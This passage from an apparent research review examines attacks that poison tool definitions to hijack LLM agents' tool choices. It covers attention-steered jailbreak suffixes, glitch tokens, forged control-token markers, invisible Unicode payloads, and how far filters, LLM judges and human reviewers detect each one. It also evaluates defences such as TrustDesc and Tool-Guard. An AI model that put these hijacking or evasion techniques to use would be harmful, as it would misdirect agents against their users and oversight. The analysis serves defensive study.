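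Chen tested how attention affects tool selection by adding a constant to the attention scores of one tool's definition, in every head and layer. In 13,440 trials with six tools each, the models chose the correct tool 19% of the time when the constant added to its scores was −12 and 97% when it was +12. Boosting a wrong tool instead reduced the correct tool's probability to 2%. Attention to a definition can therefore determine which tool a model picks. The effect also appeared in newer models, including Qwen3 8B.

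These changes are very large, though. Adding 8 to a score multiplies its exponential by nearly 3,000, so a definition with 5% of a head's attention would end up with more than 99%. A few changed words are unlikely to do that in every head at once. When the models wrote their calls freely instead of choosing from a list of names, adding 8 reduced the share of calls with the right name from 93% to 20%. Adding 2, which would raise 5% to about 28%, corrected 67% of the failures and turned 4% of the successes into failures.

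Much of the effect came from the tool's name, which is part of the boosted text and which the model may copy. On the 900 leaderboard tasks, boosting the correct tool's whole definition by 8 corrected 90.9% of the failures and broke 2.7% of the successes. Boosting the definition without the name corrected 43.9% of the failures but broke 38.7% of the successes, and overall accuracy fell from 78.0% to 57.4%. Extra attention to a description can evidently push a model away from the tool it describes, which is a problem for an attacker who controls only the description.

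The layer also matters. In two models, boosting the correct tool only in the last quarter of the layers worked better than boosting it in every layer, while boosting it in either of the first two quarters made the right choice less likely. MindGuard gives the most weight to the middle layers. Its total may therefore be a useful sign of poisoning without measuring the attention that decides the call.

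Chen's experiments involved no attacker and no poisoned text, and no one seems to have intervened on attention to an adversarial tool definition. Researchers should be able to do this with the function hijacking strings, because those strings work on open models. They could block attention to the string in the last layers and see whether the model returns to the correct function.

Belkhiter and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that attention explains why their search was quicker when the attacked function came first. Chen's measurements give this limited support. The correct tool's lead in attention was largest when it came first in the list (0.045), slightly smaller when it came last (0.041) and smallest when it was in the middle (0.027). But the models' success rate hardly varied with position, so these differences in attention had little effect on which tool they chose.

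### Steering attention on purpose

Attackers can add an attention term to the loss that their search minimizes. *AttnGCG* (2024) did this for jailbreaks. According to Ben-Tov and colleagues, it rewarded suffixes that drew more attention from the beginning of the model's reply in the last layer. *AttnGCG* reports better results than ordinary GCG, both on the models used in the search and on others, but the attack transferred poorly to the latest commercial models at the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

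Ben-Tov and colleagues instead rewarded attention from the formatting tokens before the reply, across almost all layers. They optimised each suffix on a single harmful request and tested it on many others. The reward raised the average share of requests on which a suffix worked from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. The rise on Qwen2.5, from 35.1% to 38.6%, could be due to chance. A single-request search can therefore produce more widely useful suffixes without extra computing.

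Attackers can thus steer attention deliberately, at least when they have the model's weights. It is uncertain whether this would work as well in a tool definition, because a jailbreak suffix comes immediately before the formatting tokens it affects, while a tool definition usually comes near the start of the context, separated from those tokens by other definitions, the developer's instructions and the user's request.

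Readable adversarial descriptions may work without drawing unusual attention from the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much a suffix contributed to the attention output just before the reply, and found that GCG suffixes contributed about 1.5 times as much as other kinds of text, including hand-written jailbreaks. If tool definitions follow the same pattern, checking for high attention would be more likely to catch function hijacking strings, which already look like nonsense, than the fluent descriptions produced by TSA or ToolHijacker's gradient-free version.

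## Tokenisation and character encoding

Attention works on tokens, so how a tokeniser splits a tool definition affects everything the model does with it. Adversa AI lists tokenisation quirks as another way for adversarial wording to work. Researchers have documented several, and one can change which tool an agent calls while the text stays the same. But the experiment that showed this used a tool's output containing an undisguised command, and nobody seems to have tried the same with a tool definition.

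### How a tokeniser splits a tool name

Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. A program starts with a large collection of text, split into bytes (the units in which computers store characters), which serve as the first tokens. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, merges them into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary, and repeats. Common words end up as single tokens and rare ones as several. To split new text, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order, so the same text always produces the same tokens.

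Suppose a tiny tokeniser has learned eight merges. The table shows them applied to the tool name `get_weather` and to the same name with one letter missing.

| Merge | With the correct spelling | With one letter missing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | g e t _ w e a t h e r | g e t _ w e t h e r |
| t + h | g e t _ w e a th e r | g e t _ w e th e r |
| e + r | g e t _ w e a th er | g e t _ w e th er |
| th + er | g e t _ w e a ther | g e t _ w e ther |
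| g + e, then ge + t | get _ w e a ther | get _ w e ther |
| e + a | get _ w ea ther | no change |
| w + ea | get _ wea ther | no change |
| wea + ther | get _ weather | no change |

The correct name becomes three tokens and the misspelled name becomes five. A person might not notice the typo, but the model receives "w", "e" and "ther" instead of the token for "weather" and has to infer the meaning from those pieces. Strings that look identical can also give the tokeniser different input. For example, computers store the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic letter that looks like it as different bytes.

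Tokenisers also differ between models, because developers build them from different texts and choose different vocabulary sizes. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists vocabularies of 32,000 tokens for Llama 2, 128,256 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for the first Gemma models. A name that is a single token in one model may be several tokens in another, so an attack that depended on a particular split would probably transfer badly.

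### Rarely trained tokens

A tokeniser and its model are usually trained on different text. Some tokens, such as fragments of usernames, are common enough in the tokeniser's training text to enter the vocabulary but hardly occur in the model's training text, so the model never learns how to handle them. These "glitch tokens" can make it produce nonsense or unrelated text.

Land and Bartolo looked for such tokens in open models and checked the most suspicious ones by asking the model to repeat them. The confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokeniser but was trained on different text, had 200 confirmed tokens, while the largest GPT-2 model they tested had 67. GPT-NeoX 20B had only 10, probably in part because its tokeniser and model were trained on the same data.

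The problem persists. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models, including Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B, by asking the model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. Between 12% and 20% of tokens failed at least one of these three tests. These shares are much higher than Land and Bartolo's, mainly because the definition is broader. Depending on the model, 15% to 29% of the failing tokens failed only the counting test.

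In one harmless example, a model described a library of icons when it read "fort awesome", but a game about building forts when it read "fortawesome", which is a single glitch token.

Tang and colleagues gave models unfinished code in which a glitch token served as the name of a function or variable. On average, five models used the name correctly 52.6% of the time. The study did not test tool definitions, but this result suggests that a glitch token in a tool's name would do its author more harm than good, since an agent has to write the name exactly to call the tool. Honest developers could run into the same problem by accident, because 7.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, contained at least one glitch token.

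A glitch token in a description might affect how a model reads the rest of the text, but the evidence is mixed. When Tang and colleagues replaced glitch tokens with other tokens that spell the same text, accuracy on questions about the surrounding words changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. But on harmful requests with glitch tokens inserted, the same replacement cut the share of unsafe answers from 23.4% to 6.1%. Glitch tokens can evidently weaken a model's safety training, but these results don't show that they can steer the model towards a chosen tool.

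### Alternative splits of the same text

That repair is possible because a vocabulary usually allows the same text to be split in many ways. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) point out that Llama 3 splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin". They found that unusual splits of a harmful request can get around the safety training of three models.

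Models otherwise handle unusual token splits fairly well. Zheng and colleagues tested three models on 20 benchmarks with the text split into tokens at random. Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B 73.1%. Some unusual splits improved performance. Llama 3.1's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the researchers grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left.

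Results in English may overstate how well models handle unusual token splits. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that, averaged across languages, these splits reduced the performance of Llama 3.1 8B by 23.7%, Qwen3 8B by 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B by 9.9%. The models were most sensitive in languages whose words the tokeniser already breaks into many pieces. Developers can reduce the problem by varying the splits during training, according to *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026).

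None of these experiments involved tool definitions. Researchers can feed a model any split they like, but the author of a tool definition supplies only text, which the model's tokeniser splits in its one standard way. Some token sequences are unreachable, meaning that no text produces them. This also affects token-by-token gradient searches. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing attacks, detected unreachable candidates that earlier software had accepted, in some cases up to 15% of them. To get a different split, an attacker has to change the text itself, though a lookalike letter or an invisible character can do this without a reader noticing.

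### Reserved control tokens

Developers use reserved control tokens to show a model where the system prompt ends, where the user's message begins and which text is a tool call. These tokens differ between model families such as Qwen, Mistral and Granite. In the Qwen3 format that *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reproduces, the tool definitions sit in the system turn, between their own markers.

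The control-token markers of open models are public, so an attacker can type the same characters into any text that an agent will read. Many tokenisers turn those characters into the real control token. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) audited 256 chat tokenisers and found that all of them did this by default. A common safety setting still left 56.6% of them exposed, mostly because the setting ignores the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning.

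In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much the control token itself contributes to an attack. They put forged markers and an instruction to call a harmful tool into the result of an earlier tool call. The text was the same in every condition, and only its encoding changed. Encoding a marker as ordinary tokens makes the input longer, so in the comparison condition they split ordinary words elsewhere into more tokens until both versions were the same length. The table shows how often the agent called the attacker's tool in 400 cases.

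| Model | Markers as control tokens | Markers as ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 84.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 75.3% |

On three of the four models, the encoding determined whether the attack usually worked or usually failed. Qwen3 8B seems to use reasoning to recognise a forged boundary from its text. When the researchers suppressed that reasoning, the gap between encodings grew from 8 to 50 percentage points. An earlier study by Deng and colleagues found no effect on Qwen3 8B, but their measure was already so close to 100% that it could hardly have risen further.

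Zhan and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that control tokens appear only at real boundaries during training, so the model learns to treat them as a sign that someone with the right to give instructions is speaking.

Yang and colleagues found a smaller effect in a different set-up, where the attacker tried to make five models print a certain string. Under a simple system prompt, a forged user turn worked 99.9% of the time with real control tokens, 92.8% without them, and 93.0% with a misspelled imitation of the marker. This fits *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), which found that models infer who is speaking from both style and markers, and rely on style when the two conflict.

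The two results can be reconciled. In Yang and colleagues' test, the injected instruction worked 62.5% of the time with no marker, which left little for the control token to add. The control token mattered much more when the system prompt told the models to treat the user's message as data. Removing the token then cut the attack's success rate from 98.3% to 50.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 99.0% to 23.3% on Ministral 3 8B.

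This is the strongest evidence that tokenisation can redirect an agent, but it only partly supports Adversa AI's claim. The control token strengthened a plain command that anyone could read. Zhan and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could not change the tool definitions. If the software handles all text the same way, a forged marker in a definition would probably become a control token too, but it might help the attacker less because definitions are often already in the system prompt. Both studies used open models that the researchers ran themselves. Some commercial services reject text that contains such markers.

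### Characters that do not appear on screen

Some characters are stored in a file but are invisible on screen. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) used tool definitions from three MCP server implementations to show that what a person approves can differ from what the model receives. The test did not include a language model, so it gives no evidence about how models choose tools.

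Attackers usually use invisible characters to disguise ordinary tool poisoning, and their presence is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing looks malicious. A person reading an approval dialog can't see them, but they remain in the raw text, where each has its own numerical code. A program can therefore list them without interpreting the description. Some legitimate text contains invisible characters, for example to join the parts of an emoji, but a long run of them in an English description of a weather tool has no obvious innocent explanation.

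### Does tokenisation change which tool a model picks?

The spelling of a tool's name affects which tool a model chooses. *RoTBench* (2024) found that errors in tool names hurt models more than errors in parameter names. But according to *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026), RoTBench's harder levels include random strings and names swapped between tools, which mislead a model however the tokeniser splits them. In a single case from *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a model picked `country_info.capital` instead of `cou_info.cap`, which the benchmark had marked as correct, but a person would probably have made the same choice.

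In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) asked small models to suggest 32 names for each tool from its description, then gave the tool the name with the most close variants among the suggestions. On *RoTBench*, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in picking the right tool from 58.1% to 68.6%. An attacker could use the same method to make models more likely to pick a particular tool.

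The benefit of renaming tools doesn't seem to depend on tokenisation, though. Lee and colleagues also asked two people with a background in software engineering to choose more intuitive names. On a test of telling similar tools apart, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.5% with the original names, 69.3% with the people's names and 70.4% with the model's own. The people were aiming for clarity rather than particular tokens, yet their names improved the score nearly as much as the model's did.

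There is therefore little direct evidence that changing the tokenisation of a tool definition can change which tool an agent chooses. A proper test would keep every character of the definition the same and change only how it is split into tokens, much as Zhan and colleagues did with markers. Researchers could do this on an open model, with one competing tool that does the same job and one that does a different job. As a control, they would create the same number of extra tokens by splitting text elsewhere in the prompt. They would also vary the order of the tools. They would need to select the most effective splits on one set of requests and test them on another, so that splits that worked by chance don't count as successes.

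A positive result would show that token splits matter, but not that an attacker can use them, because a tool's author controls only the text. The next step would be to compare ordinary spellings that people find equally clear, such as `get_weather` and `getWeather`, on models whose tokenisers split them differently. If each model more often chose the spelling its tokeniser kept in larger pieces, tokenisation would be a likely cause. If all the models more often chose the same spelling, the more likely explanation would be that it was more common in the code they were trained on.

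## Tests of whether filters and people notice

Adversa AI says an adversarial tool definition would not look obviously malicious and that detecting one is "Currently impossible". Researchers have run automatic filters on several of the attacks described so far, and one group has shown the descriptions to people as well. Some attacks almost always go unnoticed, but a simple filter catches others most of the time.

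### What "not obviously malicious" can mean

The phrase has at least five meanings, and an attack can fit some without fitting the rest:

- The definition contains no command to the model.
- It contains no odd characters or gibberish.
- The agent never calls the poisoned tool, so a log of tool calls won't show it.
- The call that the agent does make is valid and permitted. In the attacks that *MindGuard* (2025) addresses, for example, the agent calls a legitimate tool, and only the purpose or the arguments are wrong.
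- The description reads like honest promotion, so nothing in it separates an attacker from a keen seller.

The table applies these meanings to the attacks' published examples.

| Attack | No command | No odd text | Agent never calls the poisoned tool | Valid, permitted call | Reads like honest promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function hijacking strings | Yes | No | No | Usually | No |
| ToolHijacker, gradient-based | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
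| ToolHijacker, gradient-free | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *MCP-ITP* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Attractive Metadata Attack* | Yes | Yes | No | Valid, but breaks the developer's privacy rule | The description does, the parameters don't |
| TSA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

No attack fits all five. The third and fifth are hard to combine because sellers promote a tool to get it called.

### Perplexity and known answers

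A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)])

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. Their natural logarithms average −1.38, so the perplexity is exp(1.38), or about 4.0. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If an odd fragment with a probability of 0.0001 replaces the third token and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 22.4. The filter flags any text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

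Perplexity is averaged over the whole text, so a few odd tokens in a long description can go undetected. If 35 of 40 tokens have a probability of 0.2 and five consecutive ones have a probability of 0.001, the text has a perplexity of 9.7, compared with 5 without the odd tokens. A filter with a threshold of 20 would let it through. Windowed perplexity avoids this by scoring short stretches separately and flagging the text if any of them exceeds the threshold. A window covering just the five odd tokens would score 1,000. But an unusual product name or a scrap of code in a harmless description can also produce a high-scoring window.

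Neither version measures meaning, so a fluent lie scores as well as a fluent truth.

In known-answer detection, the defender gives a model a simple task, such as repeating a secret phrase, and puts the text under test after it. If the model fails to repeat the phrase, it has probably followed the text instead, and the filter flags the text. Because this measures whether a text distracts a model from an unrelated task, it can miss an instruction that matters only when the model is choosing a tool.

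Shi and colleagues tried all three filters on ToolHijacker in the earlier version of their paper. That version used seven malicious descriptions per collection for each variant of the attack. They set the perplexity thresholds using 100 honest descriptions from each collection, aiming to limit false alarms to, say, 1%.

| Filter | Collection | Gradient-free descriptions caught | Gradient-based descriptions caught | Honest descriptions flagged |
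|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | MetaTool | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 199 |
| Known-answer detection | ToolBench | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0.01% of 9,650 |
| Perplexity | MetaTool | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 1.01% of 199 |
| Perplexity | ToolBench | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 0.85% of 9,650 |
| Windowed perplexity | MetaTool | 1 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 0 of 199 |
| Windowed perplexity | ToolBench | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2.99% of 9,650 |

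Shi and colleagues report that windowed perplexity missed 85.71% of the gradient-free descriptions on MetaTool (six of seven), with a false-alarm rate below 1%. With only seven descriptions, the filter's true catch rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 58%. The false-alarm rate is more certain, though zero false alarms out of 199 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

The gradient-based descriptions were easier to catch, probably because swapping single tokens damages the prose. On MetaTool, windowed perplexity found three of the seven with no false alarms. On ToolBench, it found two but also flagged about 289 benign descriptions.

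The function hijacking strings should be even easier to filter because they are gibberish. If they are, the attack whose effect on an agent is closest to Adversa AI's description is also the one an ordinary filter would most easily stop.

Perplexity is of little use for detecting fluent rewrites. Sneh and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, to score tool descriptions before and after their rewriting loop. The rewritten descriptions had lower perplexity on average, and the two distributions overlapped almost completely. A filter that flagged unusually low perplexity would also flag well-written legitimate descriptions.

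The rewritten descriptions were also typically much longer, and when Sneh and colleagues plotted length and perplexity together, the two groups mostly separated. They suggest that a simple classifier could use this separation. But they compared text written by a language model with older text written by people, so such a classifier might just detect AI writing. Many honest developers now have a model write their documentation, and Anthropic advises developers to write detailed descriptions. The separation might disappear if the comparison used honest developers' AI-written descriptions.

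### Scanners and AI judges

MCP scanners are programs that inspect a server's tools before an agent uses them. The simplest search tool definitions for fixed patterns of characters. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner in this mode, with its language model switched off, on 1,907 agent sessions. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of the other sessions, so flagging sessions at random would have worked as well. It missed commands in unfamiliar wording. The test was partly unfair because some attacks changed only a tool's code, which nobody can detect by reading the definition.

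Another kind of scanner looks for dangerous capabilities. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports that its scanner detected 367 of 491 poisoned tools (74.7%) from the MCPTox benchmark. Plain-language tool poisoning is therefore often detectable. But the most frequent warning was that a tool could write files, which many legitimate tools also do.

In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026), two types of trained classifier separated malicious tool descriptions from harmless ones well. No single feature was enough to identify the malicious descriptions, so the classifiers had to rely on each description as a whole. Such classifiers learn from known attacks, so a good score doesn't show that they would recognise a new kind of attack.

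Many newer scanners use a language model to judge whether a definition is malicious. The model can recognise a fluent command that a perplexity filter would miss. But if it reads only the definition, it can't tell what the tool's code does, and it may wrongly flag a tool whose functions are legitimate but powerful. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports that a Cisco product with an AI judge raised false alarms for this reason.

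Li and colleagues tested whether two detectors that use a language model would flag the false preconditions from *MCP-ITP*. The detectors were Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard and one they call Oracle. They ran each on the poisoned tools from their 548 cases. AI-Infra-Guard flagged 0.3% with Qwen3 14B and 1.0% with o1-mini. Oracle flagged 22.0% and 31.4% with the same two models, respectively.

The 0.3% detection rate in the paper's abstract reflects the scanner's weakness as much as the attack's strength. With o1-mini, AI-Infra-Guard flagged only 17.2% of the hand-written poisoned tools, which contain open commands, while Oracle flagged 77.4% of them. The rewriting loop made the tools harder to detect, but Oracle still caught almost a third of the rewritten ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that detection rises when the judge is a stronger model, and both of their judges are weak by current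 standards. Their detection rate counts only poisoned tools, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the detectors would flag.

Mo and colleagues put the judgement in the hands of the agent itself. They added rules to its system prompt telling it to reject tools that looked adversarial or anomalous. When the attacker knew the agent's field, success rates fell by at most 6.6 percentage points, and on Qwen2.5 32B by only 0.1. When the attacker did not know the field, the rules helped more:

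| Model | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.6% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 39.0% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 11.2% |

A tool that has little to do with the task probably looks more out of place. But an agent's failure to reject a tool is weak evidence that the tool looks innocent. When the researchers combined the attack with an open command to use the tool, the agents called it 97 to 100% of the time despite the rules.

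The published paper's abstract adds that the attack "remains effective" against auditor-based detection but gives no rate. An attack can remain effective even if auditors catch half of the malicious tools, so this wording doesn't establish that auditors usually miss them.

### Why false alarms matter

Almost all tools in a marketplace are presumably honest, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real finds. Suppose that a marketplace has 10,000 tools and 10 of them are poisoned. Its filter catches 14.29% of poisoned tools, as windowed perplexity did with ToolHijacker's gradient-free descriptions on MetaTool, and flags 1% of honest ones. On average it will find

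10 × 0.1429 = 1.4 poisoned tools

and raise

9,990 × 0.01 = 100 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in 71 is real. The next table shows what happens with a much better catch rate and several false-alarm rates.

| Poisoned tools caught | Honest tools flagged | Real finds | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.29% | 1% | 1.4 | 100 | 1.4% |
| 85% | 1% | 8.5 | 100 | 7.8% |
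| 85% | 0.1% | 8.5 | 10 | 46% |
| 85% | 30% | 8.5 | 2,997 | 0.3% |

A marketplace could cope with the first filter's false alarms, since one person could read about 100 short descriptions in a day. But the filter would still miss eight or nine of the ten poisoned tools, which is the bigger problem. At a false-alarm rate of 30%, the reviewer would have 3,000 tools to check and would probably start to dismiss the warnings.

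Some existing scanners flag many harmless tools. *MalTool* (2026) tested several scanners on harmless real-world tools. AI-Infra-Guard and a scanner from Ant Group flagged between 30% and more than 50% of the tools in most categories. Two of the researchers examined 200 flagged tools by hand, including the source code, and found no explicit malicious behaviour in any of them. VirusTotal, a general malware scanner, flagged none of the harmless tools, but a scanner that flags almost nothing could get the same result.

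AI-Infra-Guard flags many harmless tools in one study but few poisoned ones in another. It was probably tested on different material, because *MalTool* is concerned with malicious code and *MCP-ITP* with wording. A detection rate from one study therefore can't simply be paired with a false-alarm rate from another.

### Human readers

People can notice an attack when an application asks them to approve a tool call. Cline, a coding agent, shows the tool's description in its approval dialog. Dai and colleagues point out that a user could recognise an undisguised command there and refuse the call.

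Twenty people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, took a test of this kind of recognition. The test had 20 sets, each with one honest description and five malicious versions of it. Five people ranked each set from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6), for 100 rankings in all. Guessing would give every version an average rank of 3.5.

| Description | Average rank |
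|---|---|
| Honest original | 4.03 |
| TSA | 4.00 |
| Advertising style from *MPMA* | 3.90 |
| *Attractive Metadata Attack* | 3.81 |
| ToolHijacker, gradient-free | 2.68 |
| Copy of the honest description in a tag marking it as important | 2.57 |

Only the last two differed significantly from the honest original. Dai and colleagues conclude that people can't distinguish TSA's descriptions from honest ones. The near-identical averages support this, but a study with 20 participants could easily miss a modest difference. Ranking also made the results harder to interpret, because two of the six descriptions were much more blatant than the others, and participants who concentrated on those two may have ordered the other four almost at random.

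The participants weren't very good at spotting the blatant descriptions either. If they had always ranked the tagged copy and ToolHijacker's description as the two most suspicious, the average rank of those two would have been 1.5 instead of about 2.6. The participants were looking for suspicious text and had an honest version to compare it with. A user busy with a task has neither advantage and would probably notice less. A security engineer might notice more, but the study did not test security engineers as a separate group.

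### Whether detection is impossible

Dai and colleagues also ran five detectors on descriptions from each attack. MCP-Scanner (from Invariant Labs), MCP-Shield and MCP-Guard combine keyword rules with a language model. The other two use only a language model. One, from the *MPMA* team, checks for malicious intent. Dai and colleagues adapted the other, which they call LLM Detector, from a defence against prompt injection. The table gives the share of malicious descriptions that the detectors flagged. Where there are two figures, the first is for TSABench and the second is for MetaTool.

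| Attack | The three MCP scanners | Detector from *MPMA* | LLM Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged copy | 100% | 4.25%, 0% | 90.1%, 71.7% |
| ToolHijacker, gradient-free | 0 to 8.51% | 8.51%, 8.51% | 85.3%, 78.7% |
| Advertising style from *MPMA* | 0 to 2.12% | 0%, 0% | 0.1%, 0% |
| *Attractive Metadata Attack* | 0 to 2.12% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| TSA | 0 to 6.36% | 4.25%, 2.12% | 0%, 0% |

The percentages fit a sample of 47 descriptions per collection, so TSA's worst result, 6.36%, would be three descriptions. With zero detections out of 47, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 6%. LLM Detector's verdict can vary, so the researchers averaged its results over 20 runs.

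These results disprove the claim that detection is impossible, at least for ToolHijacker's gradient-free descriptions. A language model with a suitable prompt caught about four-fifths of them, although the same kind of text had escaped known-answer detection completely and perplexity filters almost completely. The detector from *MPMA* also uses a language model but caught only 8.51%, so detection depends heavily on what the model is asked.

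Dai and colleagues did not publish false-alarm rates for the five detectors, which weakens this evidence. They dropped a sixth, PromptLocate, because it flagged every honest description. PromptLocate looks for text that directs a model to act, and tool descriptions normally contain such text. LLM Detector would probably flag few honest descriptions, because it flagged almost none of the descriptions from TSA, *MPMA* and *Attractive Metadata Attack*, which read much like honest ones.

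Shi and colleagues' test of windowed perplexity partly fills this gap because it includes benign descriptions. The filter caught three of seven poisoned descriptions and flagged none of the 199 benign ones. The result is small, but it is enough to show that detecting gradient-based text is not "impossible" either.

The claim is much closer to the truth for TSA and the other attacks that rely on mild promotion. All five detectors missed nearly all of these descriptions. Better detectors may catch somewhat more, since all these attacks leave statistical traces, such as frequent use of certain words of praise. But an honest seller could have written TSA's published example, so a detector that reads only the description can't flag it without also flagging honest tools advertised the same way.

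## Trials of defences that do not need to recognise the text

Even a poisoned description that no detector can flag does harm only if it reaches the model and changes a decision that the application then carries out. A defence can interrupt any of these steps without judging whether the text is malicious. Researchers have tried discarding the supplier's description, keeping it away from decisions about other tools, freezing it after approval, training models to ignore commands in it, and restricting what a misled agent can do.

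### Writing the description from the code

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, throw the supplier's description away and have a language model write a new one from the tool's source code. The agent never sees the wording that an attacker has optimised. Their system, TrustDesc, works in three stages:

1. A program finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool and traces which other functions it can reach. A language model then cuts any code that this particular tool never uses, since one server often holds many tools that share code.
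2. The program deletes all comments, because an attacker could write to the model there too. It shortens the names of functions and variables to 20 characters, and a model strips promotional words from them. A language model then describes what the remaining code does and what inputs it takes.
3. An agent tests the description by running the tool. One spreadsheet tool, for example, rejects formulas that don't begin with an equals sign, but the first draft of its description said that the tool added the sign itself. The test run failed, so TrustDesc corrected the description.

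Ye and colleagues tried TrustDesc on 52 tools from 12 real MCP servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the new ones. The researchers derived half the tasks from the new descriptions, which may have favoured those descriptions, so the gain is weak evidence of an improvement. But the new descriptions weren't much worse, since at most two tasks succeeded only with the originals. Each description is written only once, at installation, which took about 26 seconds and cost 1.3 US cents with Gemini 3 Flash.

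The evidence on security is thinner. Ye and colleagues took seven published poisoned tools, five with commands and two with inflated claims, and found none of the harmful wording in the new descriptions. They compared the texts without running an agent, and the result almost follows from the design.

A more demanding test let the attacker, Gemini 3 Flash, rename functions and variables in copies of 12 tools over 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose between each copy and its original. It chose the copies between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, with no upward trend across rounds. Each round had only about 48 choices, so if the true rate were 50%, chance alone could move the result by about 14 points either way. The attack probably gained little, though a real attacker could search for longer and would keep the best version.

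TrustDesc needs the source code, which rules out closed and remote tools. This is a serious limit. Ye and colleagues drew 20 servers at random and had to drop eight because they were remote or required a paid account.

Ye and colleagues also assume that the code does nothing overtly malicious, and leave detecting malicious code to malware scanners. TSA's attacker breaks this assumption by publishing a working copy of an honest tool and hiding a harmful function in the copy. TrustDesc would describe the visible function accurately, and the agent might then pick the copy about half the time. The test runs remove false claims but don't check for omissions, so a secret upload could go unmentioned. A dishonest supplier could also run different code from what they publish.

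Even an accurate description may not stop an agent from choosing a worse tool. Ye and colleagues found that agents chose a copy of a tool 18.8% of the time when it had one feature disabled, but 41.6% of the time when it had its security checks removed instead.

### Separating tools from each other

In many attacks the agent never calls the poisoned tool, whose description instead makes it misuse another one. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, designed a defence called Tool-Guard for this case. (They are a different group from the inventors of ToolHijacker.)

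Suppose a user asks for their bank balance, and the poisoned description of a currency converter falsely claims that the agent must make a transfer first. Tool-Guard responds as follows:

1. The agent plans the transfer. Before the application runs it, a language model checks whether the step fits the user's request and whether the arguments come from that request or from earlier results.
2. The transfer fails the check, so Tool-Guard moves the *transfer* tool to a separate list.
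3. The agent plans again, considering the two lists separately. The converter's description should no longer affect decisions about transfers, so the agent simply looks up the balance.

Tool-Guard thus isolates the tool that the attacker wanted to misuse without having to work out which description was poisoned. The transfer tool remains available in case the user needs it later.

The developers tested Tool-Guard on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, travel and office work. They poisoned about 40% of the tools, choosing ones that agents rarely use.

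| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Tool-Guard | User's tasks completed under attack, no defence | User's tasks completed under attack, Tool-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.3% | 2.1% | 54.6% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 0% | 27.8% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.0% | 1.0% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 1.0% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.1% | 1.0% | 72.2% | 67.0% |

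With Tool-Guard, the attack almost never succeeded on any model, but the agent didn't always complete the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 60.8% of tasks with no attack or defence, and only 37.1% under attack with Tool-Guard. The developers report similarly low attack success for five OpenAI models on ASB, a benchmark with ten scenarios and more than 400 tools.

Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent when there was no attack. The delay is a bigger drawback, because tasks took about 3.7 times as long. An average banking task went from 4 seconds to almost 15.

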